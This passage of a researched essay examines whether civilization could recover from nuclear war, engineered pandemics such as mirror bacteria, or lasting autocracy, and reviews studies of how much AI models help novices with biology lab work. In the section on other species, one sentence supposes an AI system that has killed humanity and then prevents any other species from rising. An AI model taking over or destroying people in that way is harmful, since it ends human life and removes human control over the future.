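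He compared two cases. If people differ little in their ability to survive, a disaster whose severity equals the population kills everyone, and the chance of such a war is about 1 in 1,000 per year. If people differ a lot, because some are remote, well supplied or immune, deaths *D* depend on severity *S* and population *T* through 1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*, so the same disaster kills only half the population. The yearly chance of killing everyone then falls below 1 in 3 million, and the chance of leaving fewer than 100 people is 1 in 500,000. The difference between the cases comes almost entirely from an assumption about how much people's ability to survive varies, which no data can test. Someone designing a pathogen to kill everyone would also try to remove the variation that saves people in the second case.

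### Food without sunlight, farms or electricity

In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modeled how nuclear war would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, out of a world population they put at about 6.7 billion. That would still leave over a thousand times as many survivors as Case 3.

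Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. A 2018 study of a regional war, led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, found much less cooling than others had. Critics replied that the simulation left out secondary fires, such as those from broken gas lines, which helped spread the fire in Hiroshima. Rodriguez used the more pessimistic models, in which temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5–10°C in the Southern. She expected farming to continue in New Zealand, Australia and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa.

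ALLFED's director, David Denkenberger, pointed out that cold-tolerant crops could grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but farmers mostly plant them far from there, so seeds would have to travel long distances while trade was breaking down. He did not expect extinction even in extreme cases, but he considered the chance of it "non-negligible".

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States could feed itself without farms, largely by industrial means. One of the most scalable methods is to feed natural gas to bacteria and harvest the bacteria as protein. Companies already do this, mostly to make animal feed. The study covers the United States because it is probably among the best-placed countries, so the finding doesn't show that poorer countries could do the same. The factories also need gas, power and spare parts.

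A severe cyberattack on power grids would cause the opposite problem, leaving fields and sunlight intact but little industry. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, including Denkenberger, modelled such a loss in 2024 and estimated that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, and by 35–48% once those ran out. Half of today's harvest could feed billions of people if it reached them, but moving it without fuel or telephones may be harder than growing it. Losing both farms and industry would be worst, because people who lost their farms would depend on industry for food, and people who lost industry would depend on farms.

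### From a surviving band to an industrial economy

The minimum number of people needed to continue the species is probably small. Hanson set it at 100 living fairly close together, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. Rodriguez put it between 100 and 1,000, and noted that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Biologists usually define a minimum viable population more strictly, as one large enough to withstand not only inbreeding but also bad weather, disease and runs of bad luck. Rodriguez's turning point of 8,000 to 80,000 survivors is much higher than her genetic minimum, so she evidently thought these other dangers mattered more.

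Survivors would also have to find one another. Rodriguez calculated that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. For bands of 100, the area would be the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. The calculation leaves out seas and mountains, and assumes that plague survivors would want to meet strangers.

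Hanson expected a very small group of survivors to repeat most of human history, because 100 people cannot run an industrial economy and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and they could not use the techniques described in most books. He suggested stocking refuges with practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models repeated collapse and recovery, is more hopeful about stored knowledge. It recommends "recovery kits" of essential information and cites the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million samples. Both views could be right, because a million farmers could make use of a chemistry textbook that would be useless to a hundred foragers.

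Rodriguez thought a 99% loss of population would still leave plenty of people with most important skills, including chemists with doctorates. She began to worry at a loss of around 99.99%. Small populations can also lose skills over generations if too few people learn them well, as she said happened to Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats.

Estimates of how long recovery would take differ by a factor of ten. Hanson allowed up to 20,000 years for about 100 survivors to restore today's population and output, while Rodriguez guessed a couple of thousand years at most, reasoning that survivors would know what was possible and have old machines to copy. Population alone could recover faster. If it grew at 2.2% a year, roughly the record rate of the 1960s, it would recover from a 90% loss in about a century.

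For a farming society, Rodriguez put the same recovery at about 240 years, which looks optimistic. It implies growth of nearly 1% a year, about fourteen times the long-run rate for farmers in Hanson's figures. Populations with plenty of empty land can grow much faster than that average, but Europe took about as long to recover from the Black Death, a far smaller loss.

Fuel may be the harder constraint, because the first industrial revolution burned coal that was easy to reach, and much of that coal is gone. Hanson thought this would matter little, since economic growth does not seem to depend much on natural resources. But countries that lack fuel today can import it, which survivors could not do. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that industrializing might be easier the second time, because ruined cities would be full of refined metal and abandoned mines would give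 access to coal that people in the eighteenth century could not reach. The philosopher William MacAskill was more worried in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and gave insurance against collapse as one reason to leave accessible coal in the ground.

Ord's case is stronger for metal than for fuel, because people can reuse scrap metal but not burned coal. An industrial revolution without coal seems possible, since charcoal can smelt iron and rivers can drive generators, but it would probably be slower, and nobody knows by how much.

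### Second catastrophes and stalled recoveries

Critics of Rodriguez's study most often object to its scope, because she asked only whether a collapse would lead "fairly directly" to extinction and left out later catastrophes, centuries of stagnation and lasting dystopia. She stated these limits, but readers omit them when they quote her low probabilities as the risk of existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a related distinction between recovering by a particular date and avoiding a permanent loss. Survivors could miss every target date and still recover eventually, or they could rebuild quickly and then destroy themselves.

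On stagnation, Rodriguez replied that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for at least 100,000 years, so natural disasters seldom threaten the species. If survivors had a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out each year and recovery took 2,000 years on average, they would die out before recovering about 2% of the time. If recovery took Hanson's 20,000 years, the figure would be about 17%. Survivors might also face dangers that early humans did not, including leftover weapons and whatever pathogen or climate damage had caused the collapse.

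Civilization might also collapse more than once. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues that what matters is the chance of eventually reaching a good and lasting state, which may take several recoveries. Its author suspects that, on some plausible assumptions, a catastrophe that leaves survivors could reduce expected value nearly as much as extinction would, for instance by starting a cycle in which each new civilization has less energy available. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues similarly that each civilization uses up the easiest resources and leaves its successors with worse prospects.

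Suppose every industrial civilization has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety before it collapses, and survivors of any collapse have a 90% chance of rebuilding. After one collapse, humanity has about an 82% chance of eventually reaching safety. If the chance of rebuilding instead falls with each collapse as fuel runs out, from 90% to 60%, then 30%, then zero, the chance of eventually reaching safety is about 61%. The first recovery is equally likely in both cases, so studying only that recovery would not reveal the difference.

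One objection to Arepo's argument is that scarce resources mainly make rebuilding harder, and a society that rebuilt anyway might do as well as ours. This seems right if the society soon reached solar or nuclear power, but would be wrong if it spent centuries at a fragile halfway stage with powerful weapons and little spare energy.

### What kind of society would rebuild

The people who rebuilt civilization might hold worse values than people do today. Nick Beckstead, then a philanthropy researcher, argued in a 2015 essay for GiveWell that nobody understands well why recent centuries brought so much scientific and social progress. Nobody can therefore be sure that this progress would resume after a global catastrophe. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery might not have happened without particular campaigns, even in an industrial world.

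If he is right, a second industrial civilization could keep slavery. It could also be better than ours and, for example, never take up factory farming. People who see liberal democracy as a rare and lucky achievement have reason to expect it to be worse, while those who think today's values are about average do not.

Rebuilding might itself favour harsh rulers. One reader of Rodriguez's study noted that in some countries after the fall of the Soviet Union, selling a factory for scrap could pay better than running it. Survivors who lived by scavenging might learn few useful skills, and whoever controlled the stockpiles would control everyone else. Another reader feared that groups would regain access to weapons of mass destruction before they rebuilt treaties, courts or a balance of power. The first state to industrialize could then conquer the rest and establish a lasting autocracy in the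 aftermath of a misuse catastrophe.

### If another species rebuilt instead

MacAskill has also considered human extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he put the chance that another species would evolve the intelligence and culture to rebuild civilization above 50%, provided most other mammals survived. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time. If no species did so, he thought there was about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Together, these estimates imply that another civilization would replace humanity about three times in four. For anyone who values all these civilizations equally, preventing human extinction is therefore worth about a quarter of what it would be if nothing could replace us.

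The estimate for another species is very uncertain, since a technological civilization has arisen only once on Earth, as far as anyone knows. The most likely causes of human extinction would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability, according to a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*. The argument is strongest for a pathogen that infects only humans. It is much weaker for AI takeover, because an AI system that had killed humanity would probably build its own civilization and could stop any other species from starting one.

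## Biological assessments: pandemics that might leave no way back

Models of collapse start with some number of survivors and project what they could do next. They mostly don't address whether a disease could kill so many people that nobody could rebuild, or could persist in soil and water and keep killing those who tried. If people could use AI to cause such a disaster, the premise that civilization can recover from AI misuse would be false for the worst kind of misuse. No known disease comes close to being this destructive. The most worrying candidate is a kind of bacterium that does not exist yet, and some of the biologists who once hoped to make it now want to prevent its creation.

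### Why natural pandemics leave survivors

An epidemic that spreads from person to person slows as it runs out of people to infect. A disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, is the number of people an average patient infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model, people mix at random, nobody catches the disease twice, and people meet fewer others as the population shrinks. The share of people who never catch the disease, *s*, then satisfies *s* = e^(−R₀(1 − *s*)).

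| R₀ | Share never infected | Number out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |

Even with an R₀ of 10, more people would escape infection than the 8,000 to 80,000 survivors at which Rodriguez thought extinction became more likely than not. The table also leaves out patients who recover. But its figures assume that contacts become rarer. If survivors kept crowding together, a disease that killed everyone it infected might not burn out.

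Isolation also protects some people from pandemics. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Immunity varies too, because people differ in their genes and in the infections they have already had. Similar variation among rabbits helps explain why Australia still has them, although officials released the myxoma virus in 1950 to get rid of them. The virus at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and had more time to pass the virus on. The surviving rabbits also bred more resistant young.

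Disease rarely drives a species to extinction. Smith, Sax and Lafferty found in 2006 that it had contributed to fewer than 4% of recorded extinctions since 1500. The chytrid fungus, which infects amphibians, is the worst exception. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which were confirmed or presumed extinct. The fungus lives in water and infects many hosts, so it can stay in a pond after one frog species has become rare.

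The chytrid fungus suggests how an engineered threat could get past the protections people have against natural ones. A shortage of human hosts protects people only if the disease depends on human hosts. Varied immunity helps only if some people's immune systems can fight the microbe, and isolation helps only if people have enough warning and the microbe does not reach them another way.

### Doubts about extinction by pandemic

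The philosopher David Thorstad thinks common estimates of existential risk from pandemics are far too high. To end humanity, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including people in remote places, and kill nearly all of them while governments and ordinary people tried to stop it. He also doubts that anyone with the necessary skill would want to cause human extinction. States have citizens to protect, and the few groups that hoped for the end of the world have had little skill in biology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s, even though it had plenty of money and some trained scientists.

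Thorstad's complaint that the estimates rest on thin evidence is harder to answer. In an often-cited 2017 paper, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie extended a statistical pattern from past terrorism and war to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that one in ten such attacks would lead to extinction. No biological attack on record has killed anywhere near 5 billion people, and no data support the one-in-ten figure.

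David Manheim's *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) argues that the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the historical record or earlier analyses suggest. Past outbreaks happened to populations that lived, travelled and farmed differently, which counts against both confident reassurance and confident alarm.

Biosecurity researchers often reply that publishing the details of the worst cases would help attackers. Withholding them is sensible, but outsiders should not be much persuaded by an argument they cannot check. A better reply is that AI could give people who want mass death the skill to cause it. Thorstad's case also looks strongest for a disease that spreads between people. An organism that could survive without human hosts and infect most animals and plants would avoid several of the obstacles he describes.

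### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA and RNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse everything at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody makes them.

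In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The paper summarized a technical report of about 300 pages. Most of the group initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had long hoped to create them. That gives their warning more weight than one from people who had always opposed the work.

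They worry first about the immune system, which recognizes microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the processing that normally alerts immune cells, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly slip through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to humans to do this, so the same danger would apply to other animals and to plants.

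Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria or poison their competitors might also be unable to harm them. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They added that even a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts and habitats could do irreversible harm.

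### Why persistence would make rebuilding harder

If people caught a fatal infection from soil, water or animals, the danger to each survivor would not fall as the population shrank. If the infection killed 5% of the remaining people each year, their numbers would halve about every 25 years, even if the population otherwise grew at the record rate of 2.2% a year. If it killed 1% a year, the population could still grow. Whether the survivors recovered would depend on the actual death rate, which nobody knows.

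Harm to crops might matter as much as human infection. Rodriguez's case for survival depends heavily on subsistence farmers, who would keep feeding themselves when trade stopped. A microbe that killed staple crops and livestock would destroy their food too. Factories that turn natural gas into protein would not need fields, but the epidemic would kill the people who run and supply them.

If survivors had a 0.1% chance of recovering each year and a 0.01% chance of dying out, they would eventually recover about 91% of the time. If a lasting infection cut the yearly chance of recovery to 0.05% and raised the yearly chance of extinction to 0.1%, they would recover only a third of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a pandemic could make recovery unlikely without killing everyone.

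Defences could help in some places, but Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody could deploy mirror antibiotics or crops engineered to resist infection widely enough to protect whole ecosystems. Some people might still live behind filters and grow food indoors. Humanity could then survive for a long time without recovering anything like its former numbers or freedom of movement.

All of this is uncertain because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. Mirror bacteria would find fewer nutrients they could use, although Adamala and colleagues think that many environments contain enough. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from kz24.news, reports British government advisers' point that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. A real mirror bacterium might be feeble. Researchers can study how mirror molecules affect immune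 cells without making an organism, but the only complete test would be to create one, so some doubt will probably remain.

The technology is also far off. Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away, and two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Faster research would shorten those timelines, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* lists AI among the advances bringing the technology closer.

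### How governments and scientists have responded

The United States went further than most governments in July 2026, when it announced an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives microbes harmful new properties. The policy document from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR, 2026) includes creating mirror organisms in the prohibited work. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

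The ban covers only federal funding. A wider one would need new legislation, as CITI Program's guide to the policy explains. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that no government had yet outlawed mirror life and that scientists disagreed about whether to do so now. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules for dangerous research, criticized the rest of the policy because he thought its vague wording could make it too lax or too strict in practice.

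In July 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy for stopping anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* calls prevention "the only reliable defense". Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, says that governments often wait for a technology to cause harm before adjusting how they regulate it, but that containing mirror life might be impossible after the first successful experiment. RAND's researchers want the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy could start the race they hope to prevent.

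kz24.news reported that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned about mirror life in 2026, and that specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it. Few of the people calling for limits want to ban mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

A ban on creating mirror bacteria has a reasonable chance of working while doing so requires large investments and rare expertise. Mirror bacteria would also make a poor weapon, since they could infect the attacker's own people and crops. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, or governments that wrongly believe they could control the organism, may be more likely than attackers to cause a catastrophe. Such an accident would not be a misuse catastrophe, even if AI had sped up the research. Mirror bacteria are therefore better evidence that biology could cause permanent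 loss than that misuse would cause it.

### Attacks that keep coming

Misuse could also prevent recovery through a series of attacks, each of which humanity could survive. Suppose each attack kills half of all people and the population grows by 1% a year in between. The population needs about 69 years to recover from one attack. If attacks come every 100 years on average, the population still rises in the long run. If they come every 50 years, it would fall from 8 billion to 8,000 in about 3,600 years. With an attack every 20 years, the same fall would take about 560 years.

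It probably would not get that far, since attackers also need laboratories, electricity and suppliers. A bad enough collapse would take these away, and the attacks would stop. The survivors might then rebuild until attacks became possible again, and suffer another collapse. People would survive this cycle indefinitely, but civilization would never get past a certain level of technology. The calculation also assumes that defenders learn nothing from one attack to the next, which is too pessimistic. Cleaner indoor air, good protective masks and fast vaccine production would all reduce the deaths.

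How often attacks happen depends on how many people can carry one out and what share of them would try. If 1,000 people have the ability and one in 10 million would use it in a given year, the world can expect an attack about every 10,000 years. If 10 million people have the ability, it can expect one every year. The second estimate is based on the newcomers being no more dangerous than the original specialists. They may well be more dangerous, because long training and supervision probably screen out some people who would do harm.

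Nick Bostrom made a general argument from this problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning useful, or grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home. In that case, some angry or deluded person would sooner or later have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

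Bostrom hypothesized that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. He claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis was false, not that he knew it was true.

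He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The Black Death killed a far larger share of Europeans, and Europe recovered. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if civilization could recover from each disaster individually. It undermines the recovery premise mainly if the black-ball technology stays in use.

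Bostrom explored a controversial remedy. If one person in millions can cause a disaster, police would have to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeded. He described an extreme version of such policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems screen the recordings, and officials watch anything suspicious. He also thought some dangers would call for much stronger global governance.

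Bostrom conceded that such a system could serve a despot, and in one of Martin's scenarios, emergency surveillance of this kind becomes permanent. Suppose the yearly chance of an unrecoverable attack is 1 in 1,000, or about 10% over a century. If an unrecoverable attack and a permanent autocracy were equally bad, surveillance that removed the risk of attack but had a 10% chance of producing such an autocracy would bring almost no benefit over that century. It would do better over a longer period if the risk of attack would otherwise have continued.

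Governments should also try narrower measures before universal surveillance, since they can watch a few materials and services more easily than they can watch everyone. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a Homeland Security Newswire digest of recent articles, includes a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Such checks could make people much safer with little loss of freedom, though they would become less useful if attackers no longer needed outside suppliers.

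### How much AI helps so far

By early 2025, AI systems were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. These results did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do real laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with biology lab work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them only the internet, and 77 the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the kinds of work involved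 in making a virus.

AI did not help more people complete the three central tasks, which was the main measure. In the AI group, 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though that difference could be due to chance. It also got further through the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

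So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A huge effect is therefore unlikely for beginners using those models, but a modest one is quite possible.

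Beginners may have failed partly because laboratory work takes practice. But SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the AI systems often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's digest. Better models could fix that even if users became no more skilful. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models specialized in biology make fewer errors, people are getting used to working with AI, and developers can add tools to the models. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could manage without those supplies.

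AI gives beginners more help with tasks on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a result in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift* points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were still wrong. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. If so, trials with novices understate the danger from people with that training.

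Newer tests have not settled much. The AI developer Reflection compared its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, by asking novices to write plans, without any laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither model gave the novices material help. But the sample was small and included a large outlier, and a comparison between two AI models provides little evidence of how much either helps relative to no AI. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model can carry out alone. If automated laboratories become common, a beginner's lack of manual skill will be less of an obstacle.

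Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes between known and novel weapons, which matters for recovery. *CB Threat Models* explains that the policy's CB-1 level covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use existing chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Help with known weapons would mostly make survivable attacks more frequent, since humanity has already lived with the known diseases. Help with novel weapons could also raise the chance of an attack from which civilization could not recover, though most novel weapons would presumably be far less destructive than that.

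Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026 it made the same judgment about the more capable Mythos 5, but said the case was much less clear than earlier ones. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, so "below CB-2" may now be less reassuring than it was.

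There are some signs of progress towards designing novel organisms. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the host describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. This is a long way from designing a human disease, and much further from designing a mirror bacterium.

Actual misuse is harder to judge from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and said it had blocked them. Gounder (2026), a physician, stressed in *Anthropic report* that no law had required the company to act. Research that could support a weapon can also have a legitimate purpose, so the cases do not show that anyone was building one. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent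 had ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

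## Political data: how autocracies begin and end

We have much more evidence about how autocracies end than about how civilizations recover, because an average of three or four autocratic regimes have fallen each year since the Second World War. Most lasted less than thirty years. The few that lasted much longer matter most for judging whether an autocracy could be permanent.

### Leaders, regimes and countries

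Many political scientists use the data set that Geddes, Wright and Frantz introduced in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and recorded how each one fell. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, about which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. Iran has had autocratic rulers since 1925, but they count as two regimes because the clerics who took power in 1979 replaced the Shah's whole circle. The regime stayed the same when Ali Khamenei succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini in 1989.

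How durable autocracy looks depends heavily on this distinction. Dictators held power for about seven years on average, while the median regime lasted 14. The median unbroken period of autocracy, which may include several regimes, was 23 or 28 years, depending on the list of democracies used. Only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

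Some kinds of autocracy are much more fragile than others. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of falling each year, and monarchies about 2%. At those rates, a military regime has about one chance in 1,000 of lasting fifty years, and a monarchy more than one in three. Personalist dictatorships, in which one person controls policy and appointments, had the same median lifespan as military regimes, eight years. Dominant-party regimes usually lasted much longer. Long-lived autocracies are therefore mostly of the durable kinds, so the average rate for all autocracies overstates the chance that an old one will fall.

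In 2010, 54 of the 280 regimes were still in power. The other 226 had ended during a total of 4,587 country-years of autocracy, an exit rate of about 5% a year. A constant 5% rate implies a half-life of 14 years, which matches the observed median. Autocracy in a country lasts longer than a single regime, with a median of 23 to 28 years, which implies an exit rate of 2.4% to 3% a year. AI would have to cut that rate at least 35-fold to give an autocracy an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

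Nobody knows how long the surviving regimes will last, and leaving them out would make autocracy look shorter-lived than it is. Dividing the number of endings by the total years of rule mostly avoids that mistake. The resulting rate still provides no evidence about the 200th year of a modern autocracy, since none has lasted that long. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that has studied the risk of permanent totalitarianism, argues that nobody has managed to entrench an oppressive regime in unchanging form for more than a century or so. That seems right for totalitarian regimes, but hereditary monarchies have lasted longer. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six centuries and Korea's Joseon dynasty for more than five, although both changed a good deal in that time.

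### What replaces a fallen regime

How a regime falls is a fairly good guide to what follows. Geddes and colleagues found that democracy followed fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force (a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion), but nearly three-quarters of those that lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Force ended more than 80% of personalist dictatorships and more than 60% of dominant-party regimes, while military rulers more often negotiated their way out.

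These figures do not adjust for other differences between the countries, so they do not prove that force prevents democracy. For example, a ruler who has destroyed every independent institution is harder to remove peacefully and leaves less to build a democracy from.

Dictators often have personal reasons to stay in power. After losing power, 69% of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of dominant-party leaders. Among dominant-party leaders, 80% escaped all three if the country became a democracy, but only 36% did if another autocracy took over. Leaders of a well-organized party therefore risk less by giving up power than most personalist dictators do.

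Autocracies have more often given way to democracy since the Cold War. Between 1990 and 2010, democracy followed about two-thirds of the dominant-party regimes that fell and half of the personalist ones. But over the whole period of the data, monarchies fell in eight countries, and democracy replaced them in only one, Nepal.

### Why revolutionary regimes last longer

Autocracies that begin in violent social revolution last unusually long. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way reported that about 70% of revolutionary autocracies since 1900 survived for at least thirty years, compared with about 20% of other autocracies.

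Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the wars that radical governments bring on themselves. Revolutionaries who seize land, attack religion or threaten their neighbours usually provoke a civil war or an invasion. If they win, their leaders have learned to stay united against a common enemy. They also have an army and police force that the party built and that seldom turn on it. The fighting has usually also destroyed landowners, churches and other groups that might have organized opposition.

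Selection could explain part of this pattern, because a movement strong enough to win such a war might have lasted anyway. The advantages also fade as the founding generation dies. Mexico's ruling party, which grew out of the revolution of the 1910s, lost the presidency in 2000 after 71 years. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, not the 79 that 80,000 Hours gives.

A short-lived regime can do more harm than one that lasts for generations. The Khmer Rouge provoked a war with Vietnam, which drove them from power in Cambodia in January 1979, less than four years after they took it. By then, 80,000 Hours notes, they had murdered about a quarter of the population. Cambodia's population has since more than recovered, but that does not undo those deaths.

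### Liberalization from within: Spain and Taiwan

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until he died in November 1975. He tried to preserve his regime after his death by naming Prince Juan Carlos as the next head of state and relying on Luis Carrero Blanco, a loyal admiral, to run the government. Basque separatists killed Carrero Blanco in 1973. After Franco died, Juan Carlos used the powers Franco had left him to appoint a reformer, Adolfo Suárez, as prime minister.

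In November 1976, Franco's parliament voted by 425 to 59 for a law that led to the parliament's abolition and to free elections in June 1977. Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez won members over partly by persuading them that they could have careers under the new system. When some officers attempted a coup in 1981, the king ordered the army to stay loyal, and most of it did.

The Kuomintang, the party that had lost China's civil war, ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Its leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, had run the secret police for his father, Chiang Kai-shek, but in 1986 he chose not to arrest the founders of an illegal opposition party, and he lifted martial law the next year. The United States, which Taiwan depended on for weapons, had been pressing for reform. The Kuomintang also expected to win elections, and it held the presidency until 2000. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From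 Development to Democracy* (2022) that strong ruling parties in Asia often conceded democracy because they were confident they would do well in it.

Both transitions required a successor or leader who no longer shared the founder's goals, so they are examples of value drift (gradual, unintended change in the goals of a person or institution). The rulers did not have to lose a war or a street battle. Franco carefully chose his heir and supervised the boy's education, but the heir dismantled his regime after becoming king.

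### The Soviet bloc

Communist rule in eastern Europe looked secure in 1988. In June 1989, Poland's opposition won almost every seat it could contest in a partly free election. By the end of the year, communists had also lost control in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about two and a half years after the Polish election.

In a survey of East Germans after the 1989 revolution, only 5% said they had foreseen it a year earlier, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. The economist Timur Kuran reported these figures in "Now Out of Never" (1991), where he explained the surprise by supposing that people hide their opposition until enough others show theirs. For example, in a group of ten people, one might be willing to protest alone, while the others would join only once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 people were already protesting. The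 protest would stop at one person. But if one of the two people who needed two others needed only one, that person would join, then the next, until nine were protesting. An observer would see almost no difference between the two groups until the protest grew.

In Kuran's model, a regime might look stable for decades and still be one small change away from collapse, so its apparent stability is a less reliable guide to its strength. The model is better at explaining past revolutions than predicting new ones, because nobody can observe the thresholds.

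The rulers of eastern Europe had depended on Soviet troops, who crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mikhail Gorbachev refused to send them again. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the security forces let them pass. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the building where the Russian parliament was resisting.

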